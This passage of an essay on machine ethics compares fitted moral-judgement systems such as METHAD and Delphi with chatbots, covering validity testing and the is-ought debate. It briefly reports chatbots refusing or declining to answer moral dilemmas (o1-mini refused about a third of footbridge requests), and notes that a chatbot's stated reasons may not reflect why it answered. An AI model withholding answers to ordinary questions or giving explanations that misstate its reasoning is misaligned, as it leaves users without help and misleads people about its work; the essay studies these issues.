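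Delphi-Hybrid improved accuracy by 3.7% on difficult queries from the website and lowered it by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. It also lets a developer see which rule or sub-verdict produced an answer. But the rules depend on the crowd more than they appear to, because Jiang and colleagues chose the weights of 3 and 1 according to results on development data and took the majority verdict of five annotators as the correct answer to each difficult query. The test can therefore show that the rules help Delphi agree with such a majority, but not that they correct a prejudice the majority shares.

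### Description or moral judgement?

Talat and colleagues object to the whole project rather than to particular answers. They argue that such a model can at best reproduce the results of polling the population that supplied its labels, at the time it supplied them. Such results could usefully describe people's views, and researchers could compare them with surveys and other established methods. But Delphi outputs judgements about how people should act, such as "It's wrong", so Talat and colleagues call the model normative whatever its designers intended.

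Talat and colleagues compare the method with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close. Nobody can check a moral verdict the way anyone could check the ox's weight. As in the Moral Machine voting model, the verdicts would also preserve any prejudice that most labellers share, such as the prejudice against Roma in parts of Europe. Talat and colleagues also hold that societies change their moral views through open disagreement, as they did over slavery and homosexuality. A program that returns a verdict without reasons gives a dissenter nothing to argue with, and no particular person is accountable for the verdict. Talat and colleagues therefore call such models "unsafe at any accuracy".

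Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi predicts what people judge and does not prescribe a "moral truth". They released the Norm Bank as a record of particular people's judgements, without endorsing them, and say that Delphi isn't ready to guide anyone's daily decisions. They also think the emphasis on disagreement goes too far, since studies in law, anthropology and psychology have found important similarities between societies' moral systems.

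The Delphi team changed its stated aim from assessing whether language models can "make moral decisions" to assessing whether they can "predict moral judgments". *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), an early version of the critique by Talat and colleagues, quotes the original wording. The later wording appears in the revised version of Jiang and colleagues' paper.

The new wording is more accurate, but the reply only partly works. If Delphi were purely descriptive, its answers about homeless people would be errors only where they misreported the annotators' beliefs. But Jiang and colleagues compared those answers with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a moral standard from outside the data. They also used Delphi to choose the most morally positive sentences for computer-generated stories, which is a normative use. Both may be sensible, but someone has to defend the standard on moral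 grounds, which can't be done by citing the agreement rate.

The website could have met part of the objection by saying "about 70% of our American annotators would call this wrong" instead of "It's wrong". Readers would then have known whose view they were seeing and how many people disagreed.

Talat and colleagues also question Delphi's construct validity. Delphi labelled drinking soy milk "bad" for someone allergic to soy, and it answered "you shouldn't" for both a Mormon and a pregnant woman drinking coffee. These answers mix health advice and religious rules with moral judgement. Jiang and colleagues included social conventions deliberately, citing psychologists who find no coherent boundary between conventions and morality. That argument supports treating rudeness as a moral matter, but it doesn't extend to allergies, which concern health. A score on the Norm Bank therefore measures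 how well a model predicts several kinds of disapproval, only some of which are moral.

### How current chatbots come to give moral answers

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have largely taken over the role that Delphi's website briefly had, although their developers don't usually train them on a bank of moral verdicts. One source of their moral answers is the large body of text on which a model first learns to predict the next word, which contains many moral opinions. Meier expects that a chatbot's replies may therefore come to reflect majority opinion on many ethical issues.

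Human raters then see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A separate model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices, usually with a form of the Bradley-Terry model that Freedman and colleagues used for kidney patients. Developers then adjust the chatbot to favour high-scoring answers.

Many developers also write principles for their models to follow. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own draft answers using such principles, and a model does some of the raters' work by choosing which of two answers fits a principle better. Companies also set content policies, or guardrails, which can stop a chatbot from giving a definite opinion.

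In this process the label usually applies to a whole answer rather than to a moral case. A rater might prefer one reply about the bleeding Jehovah's Witness because it respects her refusal, or because it is kinder, clearer or better organised, and the reward model receives the same label either way. So it is much harder than with METHAD or Delphi to say whose moral verdicts a chatbot reproduces. Published principles help, since anyone can read and criticise them, but their text doesn't show how strongly each one affects a particular answer.

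### Ratings of chatbots' moral advice

Several studies have asked members of the public to rate moral advice from language models. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed 299 American adults explanations, written by either people or GPT-4, of why certain actions were wrong or acceptable. The participants rated GPT-4's explanations more highly without knowing which ones it had written.

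Undergraduates wrote the human explanations, and there were only ten pairs. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, attributes the difference to writing style. This is a serious alternative, because developers train chatbots on ratings that reward good writing, whereas students answering a survey have little reason to polish a paragraph.

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the column "The Ethicist" for the *New York Times*. Nine hundred participants rated advice on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, a news report on the preprint, participants rated GPT-4o's advice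 as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and nuance was the only measure without a significant difference. In another part of the study, people slightly preferred a GPT model's explanations to those of ordinary participants.

Appiah is a professional writer as well as a philosopher, so careless human prose is a less likely explanation here. But the study measures how good the advice seemed to readers, who could favour advice that most ethicists reject. METHAD and the Ethical Turing Test used ethicists' verdicts as the standard, whereas here an ethicist is one of the competitors and members of the public are the judges. Their ratings therefore can't be compared with METHAD's 75% as if both measured accuracy.

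Scientific American quotes the preprint as concluding that language models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". It also reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus advised treating such findings with caution because the column's dilemmas are so difficult. The journal article's title claims only *perceived* expertise, which is what the ratings can support.

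Holding style constant can reduce its influence. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026) did this in a pilot study with 20 dilemmas from the same column, matching the style of GPT-4's advice to Appiah's. Researchers could also ask ethicists to judge the recommendations without the surrounding prose.

### Do the same questions get the same answers?

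*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023) found that an early version of ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice and that people's judgements shifted with the advice they received. Good advice from a chatbot is less reassuring if the chatbot would have recommended the opposite on another occasion.

*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) gives figures for two somewhat later models, GPT-4o and o1-mini. Each model was asked for advice 1,000 times on each of two dilemmas. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man into the trolley's path. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the probability that two randomly chosen answers are of the same type.

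| Model and dilemma | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refused to answer | Two answers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, lever | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% | 33% |
| GPT-4o, footbridge | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% | 80% |
| o1-mini, lever | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 98% |
| o1-mini, footbridge | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% | 31% |

GPT-4o's advice on the lever depended largely on chance. The kidney studies found that people's answers were also less stable on hard cases, but a person who consults a chatbot normally sees one reply and cannot tell that the next might be the opposite. Asking several times and reporting the split would solve this problem, but it would not settle which model to ask, since the two models give sharply different answers to both dilemmas even though the same company made them. Newer models have since replaced both, so the percentages are weak evidence about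 any chatbot in use today.

### Competence and correct-looking answers

A stable answer that agrees with ethicists could still come from the wrong features of a case, as with the two-factor model that tracked only medical benefit. Psychologists try to examine the reasoning behind a verdict with the Moral Competence Test, in which people read a story and then rate arguments for and against what its characters did, from −4 to +4. The arguments correspond to the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, from fear of punishment to universal principles. A competent judge should recognise good and bad arguments on both sides, not just approve of those that support her own opinion.

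*Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* (2024) gave this test to ChatGPT 3.5 and 4.0, 50 times each. In one story, workers break into their company's offices to find proof that it is spying on them. Both versions generally rated the arguments against the workers more highly. ChatGPT 4.0 gave the stage-two argument against the break-in, which appeals to self-interest, an average rating of 2.26, but gave the stage-two argument for it only 0.32. It tended to favour arguments from the later stages, so it was responding partly to their quality, but the gap suggests that their conclusions also influenced its ratings.

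The result calls for caution because psychologists designed the test for people, and a chatbot's training text may have included descriptions of it. Two arguments from the same stage may also differ in quality.

A more direct test is to change one fact and see whether the output changes, as with a fuzzy cognitive map. Jiang and colleagues' 259 situations partly work this way. For the bleeding woman, a tester could also change her name or the order of the sentences and see whether the advice stays the same. A model that had only memorised the textbook answer about Jehovah's Witnesses might fail if the patient refused blood for a reason that textbooks don't mention. Such a test checks whether the right facts affect the answer, but it doesn't establish that the model acts for moral reasons.

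### METHAD and ChatGPT

Meier's 2026 article compares METHAD directly with ChatGPT, but its evidence about ChatGPT dates from 2023. That year, Rahimzadeh, one of METHAD's critics, and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4 a case about a woman who is 36 weeks pregnant and in labour. She needs a caesarean section because of a complication that could endanger her and the baby, but she insists on a vaginal delivery.

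ChatGPT replied with a paragraph on each of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles. Meier agrees with Rahimzadeh and her colleagues that it handled beneficence and justice well, but he finds grave mistakes in the paragraphs on autonomy and non-maleficence, where it repeatedly confused what the patient wanted with what was medically indicated. It also implied that overriding her refusal for her own sake alone would be ethically the same as overriding it for the baby's sake too. Meier thinks only the second could be justified, so in his view ChatGPT's answer fails to respect a competent refusal that endangers nobody else, such as that of the Jehovah's Witness.

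METHAD had trouble with the same kind of refusal before its developers added training cases. Meier calls the coincidence interesting, since the two systems are built so differently, but the evidence for METHAD's failure is stronger. Its developers saw the error consistently in their trials and measured it. Meier infers ChatGPT's error from its reply to one case, in which a baby was at risk. Nobody in that exchange asked about a patient who endangers only herself. Meier also warns that the faults of one model need not recur in its successors.

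The systems also differ in what a doctor gives them and what she gets back:

| | METHAD | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Up to twenty numbers | A description in words |
| Output | A number from 0 to 1 | Paragraphs of argument |
| Definite recommendation | Always | Often withheld |
| Justification | None in words | Given, but possibly not the real cause of the answer |
| What one can inspect | Named concepts and the weights between them | Very little of the network |

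A description in words can include facts that METHAD has no question about, such as the danger to the baby. Someone still has to decide what to mention, but the designers don't have to foresee it. But a chatbot's explanation may mislead. Meier cites research showing that a language model's stated reasons do not necessarily reflect why it produced an answer, and a chatbot can also invent facts. METHAD's weights do produce its output, even if they are hard to interpret.

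Whether a chatbot gives a definite answer depends on the model and the question. In the 2023 case, ChatGPT did not recommend a course of action, whereas o1-mini answered almost every request about the lever with a clear "yes".

Meier says that the different formats make a numerical comparison difficult, but a researcher could still give a current chatbot the 69 case descriptions and ask for a number from 0 to 1. The bigger obstacle is that the cases come from published casebooks. A chatbot may have been trained on those books or discussions of them, and it would then be repeating published solutions. A fair test would need new cases that ethicists had judged without publishing their verdicts, including several in which a competent patient refuses treatment and nobody else is at risk.

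## How the cases compare, and whose judgements should count

The fitted systems differ in size, method and subject, but most of their developers tested them by measuring the systems' agreement with further answers from the same source as the training labels.

| System | Who supplied the labels | Number of cases | Who chose the factors | Standard for agreement | Validity tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
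| METHAD | Casebook authors, and the team's ethicists where a book gave no answer | 69, plus altered copies | The team, following principlism | Held-out labels from the same sources: 75% | Criterion |
| MedEthEx and GenEth | The project's ethicist, plus two bioethicists' views for MedEthEx | 4 for MedEthEx, 6 for GenEth's driving rule | The team for MedEthEx, an ethicist in dialogue for GenEth | Five ethicists, one of them from the project: 88% | Criterion |
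| Moral Machine voting model | 1.3 million website visitors | 18 million choices | The researchers | A vote among the fitted models: 98% | None against people's own answers |
| Kidney exchange | 289 online workers | 28 pairs each | 100 laypeople made suggestions and the team picked three | None | None (later studies of other people measured reliability) |
| 412 Food Rescue | Donors, recipients, volunteers and staff | Up to 100 questions for many of them | The researchers, after consulting those involved | The same people's choices: about 90% | Criterion |
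| Delphi | Mostly American crowd workers | 1.7 million, many of them computer-generated | Nobody in advance, because users type free text | Held-out examples from the same collection: 93% | Criterion, and partly construct |

The systems can't be ranked by their percentages, because each percentage is measured against a different standard. Meier calls METHAD's 75% "accuracy" and defines it as agreement with the judgements of human ethicists on the same dilemmas. Elsewhere in medicine, accuracy usually means agreement with a fact, such as what a biopsy found.

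Even so, these systems are better tested than most. Dyoub and Lisi report that most work on ethical machines includes no evaluation or only an informal one, and that developers who do test against a standard usually get it from domain experts.

### When the same people write the test

When a developer takes training and test labels from the same people, the test can show whether the model has picked up their pattern of judgement, but not whether anyone else would accept that pattern.

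Two cases are partial exceptions. Delphi's developers compared its answers with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which its crowd workers had not written. In the Ethical Turing Test, the four outside ethicists had an agreement rate 15 points lower than the project's own ethicist. This gap roughly indicates how much a score can fall when someone outside the project judges, although most of the questions were training cases.

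A model's agreement with one panel doesn't determine how closely it will agree with another. Suppose a model matches its own panel's yes-or-no verdicts in 90% of cases, and a second panel agrees with the first in 80%. The model could then agree with the second panel in anywhere from 70% to 90% of cases, depending on how many of its disagreements with the first panel fall on cases where the two panels differ.

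### Ethicists

Anderson and colleagues turn to ethicists because of a weakness in Ross's theory. If only intuition can settle a conflict between duties, people can justify whatever they feel like doing by declaring the convenient duty the strongest. Someone who has to reach consistent verdicts on many cases, and defend them to colleagues, is less able to do this. Anderson and colleagues chose medicine partly because they find more agreement among biomedical ethicists than among ethicists in other applied areas.

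The philosopher Peter Singer argued more generally, in a short 1972 article called "Moral Experts", that moral philosophers know the concepts, have practice in finding bad arguments and can work on moral questions full time. He thought it would be surprising if none of this helped them reach better conclusions.

Experts in ethics are hard to identify. People trust a weather forecaster because they can see whether it rained. Nobody has a comparable record of which ethicists were right about forced treatment, so hospitals have to go by training, reputation and agreement with other ethicists. These are weaker evidence of expertise than they seem, given the experiments in which the order of cases swayed philosophers' judgements.

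Those experiments tested verdicts, but Singer's argument is most convincing about ethicists' ability to notice what matters in a case and analyse arguments. A label of 0 or 1 records neither skill, so a model fitted to ethicists' verdicts learns only from the part of their work where their advantage is most doubtful.

Some philosophers also object to deference itself. Alison Hills argues that we should aim to understand why an action is right, and that people who merely take an expert's word for it lack this understanding. The objection is weaker in a hospital than in private life, because the bleeding Jehovah's Witness needs the right decision more than she needs a doctor with moral insight. But the doctor also owes her an explanation, and the program's output of 0.12 doesn't provide one.

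### The general public

Principlism offers one argument for asking laypeople. Meier and colleagues explain that Beauchamp and Childress derive their principles from people's everyday moral convictions. If those convictions are the evidence, a survey of the public collects it directly, while ethicists only interpret it. Another argument is democratic, because kidney allocation and road safety are shared concerns, and the public pays for the institutions that manage them but did not elect the ethicists.

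Prejudice is one difficulty, as the Moral Machine showed. Another is that the same people give conflicting answers in different roles. Meier and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in which the vast majority of people favoured rules for self-driving cars that minimise casualties, but the same people preferred a car that protects its passengers no matter what. A designer would therefore get different weights depending on whether the question addressed people as citizens or as customers, and their answers can't determine which question to ask.

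The democratic argument also depends on the decision being shared. Giving the kidney to one patient means another goes without, so the public has a reasonable claim to set the policy. The bleeding woman's refusal of a transfusion takes nothing from anyone, so majority support for transfusing her would not give the doctors permission to do it.

### The people affected

Rahimzadeh and colleagues argue that developers should train such systems on the values and priorities of a narrower group, the people whom the decisions affect, such as patients, families and communities. These people know things that others don't, such as what it is like to live with a disability.

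In METHAD, patients can help enter the inputs, but the weights that determine how much their wishes count come from other people's verdicts.

WeBuildAI, the project at 412 Food Rescue, used participatory design, in which the people who will live with a system help to build it. Each participant trained a model of their own priorities, and the models then voted on where a donation should go. The participants' answers were better informed than those a website visitor gives in thirteen clicks.

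Designers who fit a system to the votes of the people it affects have to decide who is affected and how many votes each group gets. They must decide this before they can count the votes, so the votes can't settle it. People affected by a decision also have interests in it. A patient who has waited six years for a kidney has a reason to favour priority by waiting time, and a patient who is 30 has a reason to favour priority for the young. Some affected people can't take part, including infants, unconscious patients and everyone who will fall ill next year.

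People also differ in how willing they are to take part. Rahimzadeh and colleagues mention research suggesting that people's views of machine decisions in health care depend strongly on how much they trust the human system. Those who trust hospitals least may therefore decline to label cases, so a participatory system could leave out the patients with the most to complain about.

The same commentators have worked on a system that avoids much of this difficulty. It helps committees decide which researchers may use people's genetic data. People who donate their data consent to certain uses, and the system puts those terms into a form a computer can read, so that the committee can check whether a request complies with them. The people affected have already set the standard in writing, so nobody needs to infer it from their answers to dilemmas. Few bedside decisions come with such a document,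 though an advance directive is similar.

### Each patient for herself

If a treatment concerns only one patient's body, her values are a better standard than any panel's verdict. The law largely accepts this. For example, a surrogate has to choose as the patient would have chosen, a standard lawyers call substituted judgement.

Several proposed programs would help with that task. *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, a systematic review, describes three of them:

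- The Patient Preference Predictor estimates what an incapacitated patient would want from her characteristics, her circumstances and data on other people's treatment preferences.
- The autonomy algorithm would use the patient's own health records and social media.
- A third program predicts whether someone in an emergency would want resuscitation, by comparing her data with other patients'.

The fitting works as before, but the label now means "I would want this" instead of "this is right". That makes the target much clearer than METHAD's. Researchers can ask competent people what they would want, hide some of the answers from the program and see how often it predicts them.

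A high score could still mislead. Suppose the bleeding woman is unconscious and has left no document, and 95 of 100 women with her age and diagnosis would accept blood. A predictor with no data on religion would recommend a transfusion for all 100. It would be 95% accurate but wrong about all five women who would refuse. Those five are the patients who most need a predictor, since a doctor could guess what the others want.

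More personal data would help, but people's social media posts may not match what they would choose in hospital, and old statements go out of date. Meier and colleagues mention a similar worry that advance directives may not reflect what a person wants once she is ill.

A patient's preference also doesn't settle every question, since two patients may want the same kidney, or a patient may want a treatment that cannot work. There is little evidence so far on how people would use such tools. *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* analysed 44 publications, and only one of them reported empirical research.

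### Keeping the disagreement visible

A designer can also fit a separate model to each judge or panel and show all the results, instead of fitting one set of weights to everyone. For the leukaemia case, a doctor might read that nine of ten ethicists and six of ten parents of sick children would continue the chemotherapy (these numbers are invented). A single output of 0.75 would not show her that the two groups differ. Showing the results separately also avoids the problem with averaged weights, which can favour an option that no judge would choose.

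The doctor still has to act, however. If she can choose among the panels after seeing their verdicts, she can pick the one that agrees with her. The designer has then left her to decide whose judgement counts, although she has the least time to do it.

A hospital could prevent this by deciding in advance whose judgement has authority over each kind of decision, and by showing the other verdicts as dissent. The arguments above suggest how to divide that authority. A competent patient's refusal should settle her own treatment. If she cannot decide, the best estimate of her wishes should come first. The public and the people affected have the strongest claim to decide how scarce resources are allocated, within limits set by law. Ethicists would contribute most by checking which factors the model includes, how people code them and whether the labels reflect a prejudice. This division is itself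 a moral position, but a hospital can state and defend it openly more easily than it can a set of merged weights.

### Weights from another place or decade

METHAD's developers worked in Munich, but their seven casebooks are all in English. Mixing cases from several countries makes sense for a pilot study, but the result may not suit any particular hospital. If one country's ethicists give a surrogate's view much weight and another's give it little, a system fitted to both gives it a weight in between that neither group would give.

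The books also span 1989 to 2017, and medical ethics changed over that time. In 2006 Anderson and colleagues described a recent shift from paternalism by doctors to a more active role for patients. Meier and colleagues note that a growing number of authors now want doctors to consider the preferences of patients who lack full capacity. A label from 1989 may reflect older views on both points, but the map has no column for the year, so it treats all the labels as current.

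Two hospitals in the same country and decade, with the same values, can still need different weights if they see different cases. As the two-factor model showed, a fitted weight depends on the mix of cases as well as on what the judges think. A committee at a cancer centre hears many cases about exhausting treatment near the end of life, while one at a children's hospital hears many about parents who disagree with doctors.

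Meier and colleagues point out that users can adapt METHAD to regional, cultural and legal differences by adding, deleting or changing its concepts and links. But the genetic algorithm set all 54 weights together, so changing one link by hand can alter verdicts in cases unrelated to the local difference. A hospital that changed the map would have to refit it, or at least test it again on local cases.

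The debate about these tools is also geographically limited. Of the 44 publications in the review, 28 had a first author working in the United States, 14 in Europe, 1 in South Africa and 1 in South Korea.

### What an omitted factor does to the other weights

A small calculation shows how omitted-variable bias distorts the remaining weights. Suppose a panel's support for a treatment depends on the expected gain g and on the hardship h that the treatment causes:

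support = 0.8g − 0.6h

The designer forgets to include hardship, so the model has only one weight, for gain. Least-squares fitting gives this weight the value

w = 0.8 − 0.6d

where d is the average hardship per unit of gain in the training cases. (More exactly, it is the slope of the best-fitting line through zero that predicts hardship from gain.) If the most effective drugs are also the harshest, d might be 0.5, and w is then 0.5. Ten years later, gentler drugs have replaced them, d is 0, and a newly fitted model has a weight of 0.8. The panel's values have not changed at all.

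| Patient | Panel's support | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 0.9, no hardship | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Gain 0.9, hardship 1 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.72 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the old model rejects both treatments and the new one approves both, while the panel would approve the first and reject the second. Anyone who compared the two weights might conclude that ethicists had come to value medical benefit more. Refitting corrects the model for typical patients, but a patient who still needs one of the harsh drugs would now get the wrong advice.

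Held-out cases from the same hospital and period won't reliably expose the error, because they have the same relation between gain and hardship. A designer can instead compare the model's list of factors with one from domain experts, as Dyoub and Lisi did for their care robot. She can do this before collecting any verdicts, but it finds only the factors the experts think of.

Meier and colleagues expect that only larger clinical trials will show whether METHAD needs more inputs. During such a trial, doctors could report every case in which none of METHAD's questions covered something important. If many of those reports mentioned a third party, such as an unborn child, the team would know to add an input for third parties next.

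### A test programme

A better test of a system like METHAD would use new cases and ethicists who had no part in building the system, and it would need no new technology. Each ethicist would judge the cases alone, in random order and without seeing the program's output, and would judge some of them again a few weeks later. Clinicians who had not seen the verdicts would enter the numbers. Halving METHAD's margin of error, to about five points either way, would take about 290 cases.

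A second panel at another hospital would then judge the same cases, and both panels would also judge cases from the second hospital. Changing the judges and the cases separately distinguishes two explanations for a poor result. If agreement falls when only the judges change, the panels probably have different values. If it falls when only the cases change, the weights probably depended on the first hospital's mix of patients.

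Paired cases would test construct validity. Each pair consists of two patients who differ in one respect, and the judges specify in advance what the difference should do to the verdict. For the bleeding woman, the pairs might be as follows:

| Change | Effect on support for the transfusion |
|---|---|
| She is confused and cannot understand the decision | Should rise |
| The transfusion would barely improve her chances | Should not rise |
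| She is close to giving birth, and the baby is at risk | May rise |
| She has a different name | Should stay the same |

METHAD would not detect the third change because it has no question about the baby. The developers would report how often the output moved in the right direction and how often the verdict changed when it should. The training set could not include either member of a pair or an altered copy of either.

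The same cases should be used to test simple baselines, such as a rule that respects competent refusals and otherwise follows medical benefit. The published collection of 69 cases is too small to show even a fairly large advantage over such a rule. Suppose METHAD and the rule give different verdicts on a fifth of the cases, and METHAD is right on about two thirds of those. With 69 cases, METHAD would be right on 9 of 14, and two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about 40% of the time. With 300 cases, it would be right on 40 of 60, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

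The developers should publish every judge's labels, not only the majority label or the average. Readers could then calculate how much the judges agree beyond chance, which a raw agreement rate doesn't show. If two ethicists each approve 80% of treatments and answer independently, they will agree in 68% of cases by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the largest possible agreement beyond chance. If the two ethicists agreed in 75% of cases, kappa would be (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A hospital could also use the individual labels to refit the model to the judges whose authority it accepts and see which verdicts change.

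## Whether a model fitted to judgements can be called ethical

METHAD could pass all of these tests, and a critic could still deny that it is ethical, because the word covers several claims. For the bleeding Jehovah's Witness, four of them are:

| Claim | In the transfusion case |
|---|---|
| Agreement | The program opposes the transfusion, and so do the ethicists. |
| Rightness | Withholding the blood is what the doctors ought to do. |
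| Moral reasons | The program opposes the transfusion because the woman has competently refused it. |
| Justified reliance | The doctors may act on the program's advice. |

Whether a model agrees with human judgements, answers correctly, has good reasons and can be relied on are separate questions. A coin toss can give the right answer without any reasoning behind it. A conscientious doctor can act for good reasons and still choose wrongly. A program and a panel can agree and both be mistaken. People also sensibly rely on thermometers, which have no reasons.

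### Kinds of ethical agent

In 2006 the philosopher James Moor sorted machines into four kinds:

- An *ethical-impact agent* affects people for better or worse, whatever its designers had in mind. Moor's example is the robot jockeys that replaced young boys in Qatar's camel races.
- An *implicit ethical agent* behaves acceptably because of its design, like a cash machine that pays out the correct amount.
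- An *explicit ethical agent* represents ethical considerations and works out from them what to do.
- A *full ethical agent* can also justify its judgements, and has the consciousness, intentions and free will that we usually attribute to adult humans.

MedEthEx and GenEth are explicit ethical agents, because their rules refer to duties. METHAD is harder to classify, because it represents autonomy only if its "autonomy" concept has construct validity. Delphi outputs moral words, but nobody can identify a part of its network that represents a duty. None of these systems is a full ethical agent. In *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, Bellaby (2021) concludes that autonomous weapons aren't either, because their coding restricts them.

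Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, in *Moral Machines* (2009), rate machines by how independently they act and how sensitive they are to morally relevant facts. A machine has only "operational morality" if its designers foresaw the situations it would face and fixed its responses. It has "functional morality" if it can itself assess and respond to moral considerations. METHAD scores low on independence, because it only gives advice, and somewhat higher on sensitivity. Functional morality comes in degrees and doesn't require consciousness, so researchers can test for it.

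Neither scheme settles whether a machine's verdicts are right. A program that explicitly represented a racist principle and applied it correctly would be an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense.

### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume complained in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that moral writers move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how. G. E. Moore introduced the term "naturalistic fallacy" in 1903 for the related mistake of equating goodness with some natural property. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, turn these ideas into an objection to "mimetic" systems, which get their values by imitating what people do, prefer or say. Applied to a fitted model, the argument runs:

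1. The labels are facts about what people judge.
2. Facts alone cannot justify a conclusion about what anyone ought to do.
3. "The doctors should withhold the blood" is a conclusion about what someone ought to do.
4. Therefore the labels alone cannot justify it.

The general principle about facts needs careful wording. From "Few people tell the truth" it follows logically that either not everyone tells the truth or deception is ethical. The conclusion contains a moral claim, but nothing supports that part of it. Kim and colleagues therefore require the premises to ground the conclusion. For any conclusion c and its full set of premises p, they hold that

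(Nc ∧ Gc) → Np

Here Nc means the conclusion is normative, Gc means the premises alone ground it, and Np means at least one premise is normative. A philosopher who believes that moral facts are natural facts of some kind would reject this. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the fallacy is controversial, but their version of it is modest, and most of the dispute about fitted models doesn't depend on it.

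The claim that labels are mere facts is more questionable. A label of 0 can record the fact that an ethicist opposes the transfusion, but it can also stand for her judgement that the doctors should not give the blood. A developer who endorses that judgement has a moral premise and can extend it to new cases by fitting a model, without committing any fallacy. But the developer is then vouching for the label. The argument does refute a defence of the model's verdicts that cites only the agreement rate.

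Another way to make the argument valid is to add the premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues accept that this works, but they reject the premise because most people cheat a little, and a machine that copied them would do harm. People also don't want all the values they observe in others. Kim and colleagues give the examples of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist and misogynistic replies from Twitter users, and a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep right by watching orderly pedestrians but might have learned to jostle on a crowded New York street.

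These examples are stronger objections to copying behaviour than to fitting a model to verdicts. A man who cheats on his taxes may still condemn cheating when asked about it. METHAD's labels concern what doctors should do, not what they do, so its developers could use a narrower premise, such as "Doctors should do what careful ethicists would advise after studying the case." That premise isn't self-defeating, but it is a moral claim that no score on held-out cases can establish.

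The Moral Machine voting model relies on the premise that the option with the most points is the right one. Kim and colleagues challenge this premise by citing a vote at Pennsylvania's constitutional convention, where delegates decided by 77 to 45 to deny Black men the right to vote. The team's later paper, *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, similarly argues that learning norms from experience may be a good way to teach a machine, but that a norm doesn't become valid because it has evolved.

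### Can principles replace people's verdicts?

Kim and colleagues would rather base a machine's ethics on principles that they derive from the logic of action. Their main example is a person who steals a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. To test the plan without relying on anyone's intuition about theft, he has to ask whether he can rationally believe it would still work if everyone with the same reasons did the same. He can't, because the shop would install security and nobody would get away with it, so the plan fails the test.

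A second principle forbids interfering with other people's ethical plans without their informed or implied consent. A forced transfusion violates it, so a machine built on this principle would not need labelled cases of refusal.

Such a machine still uses people's opinions, but as facts to which it applies the principles. In some places drivers push into traffic without waiting for a gap, and other drivers expect this and make room. A survey could show that drivers there accept the practice, which is relevant to whether they consent to it. A survey of hospital patients might show whether they expect doctors to talk to their families.

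This use of surveys avoids the is-ought problem, but the principles need support too, and not everyone accepts that morality requires this kind of consistency. If a derivation implied that doctors may torture patients, most people would take that as proof that the derivation was faulty, using a judgement about a case as evidence against a principle.

### Considered judgements as evidence

John Rawls, an American political philosopher, explained in 1951 how judgements about cases could support moral principles. His procedure starts with competent judges, who are reasonably intelligent and well informed, open to reasons and able to imagine other people's interests. It uses only their considered judgements. The judge must have looked into the facts, have nothing to gain or lose, feel certain of her verdict, and have reached it without consciously applying a moral principle. The verdict must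 also be stable, and other competent judges must tend to reach it too. The investigator then looks for principles that would produce the same verdicts.

That search closely resembles fitting, but many of the labels in these systems would not qualify. The kidney surveys forced people to choose even when they felt uncertain. Some of METHAD's labels are predictions of what a committee would say, and its ethicists may have reached them by applying principlism. In that case the labels can't be independent evidence for principlism.

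Reproducing the judgements is only the first of Rawls's tests. Principles gain further support if they help to settle disputed cases and if competent judges accept them after open criticism. Support is strongest when a judge finds that a principle conflicts with one of her own verdicts and gives up the verdict.

Rawls later called the result of this mutual adjustment between principles and judgements reflective equilibrium. Fitting a model adjusts its weights but leaves the labels unchanged. Suppose an ethicist upholds a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of blood but overrides the refusal of an equally competent woman who fears infection. If the data describes both patients identically, a model fitted by least squares returns 0.5 for both. An ethicist seeking reflective equilibrium would ask what distinguishes them. She might find that the second woman has been misinformed about blood screening,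 and add that as a factor. Or she might realise that she finds religious reasons more respectable, and change a label. GenEth comes closest to this process because it has the ethicist revisit the cases when her labels contradict each other.

Demaree-Cotton and colleagues suggest using machine learning on a large scale to extract widely held values from psychological research. Philosophers would then bring these values into line with moral concepts and theories, revising the theories where necessary. They want researchers to check first that the intuitions don't depend on how the question was framed. They also think such a model might have an advantage over people, who have limited attention, so their intuitions about a long case change depending on which aspect they are considering. A model could consider every factor at once, though this helps only if the factors combine in long cases as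 they do in short ones.

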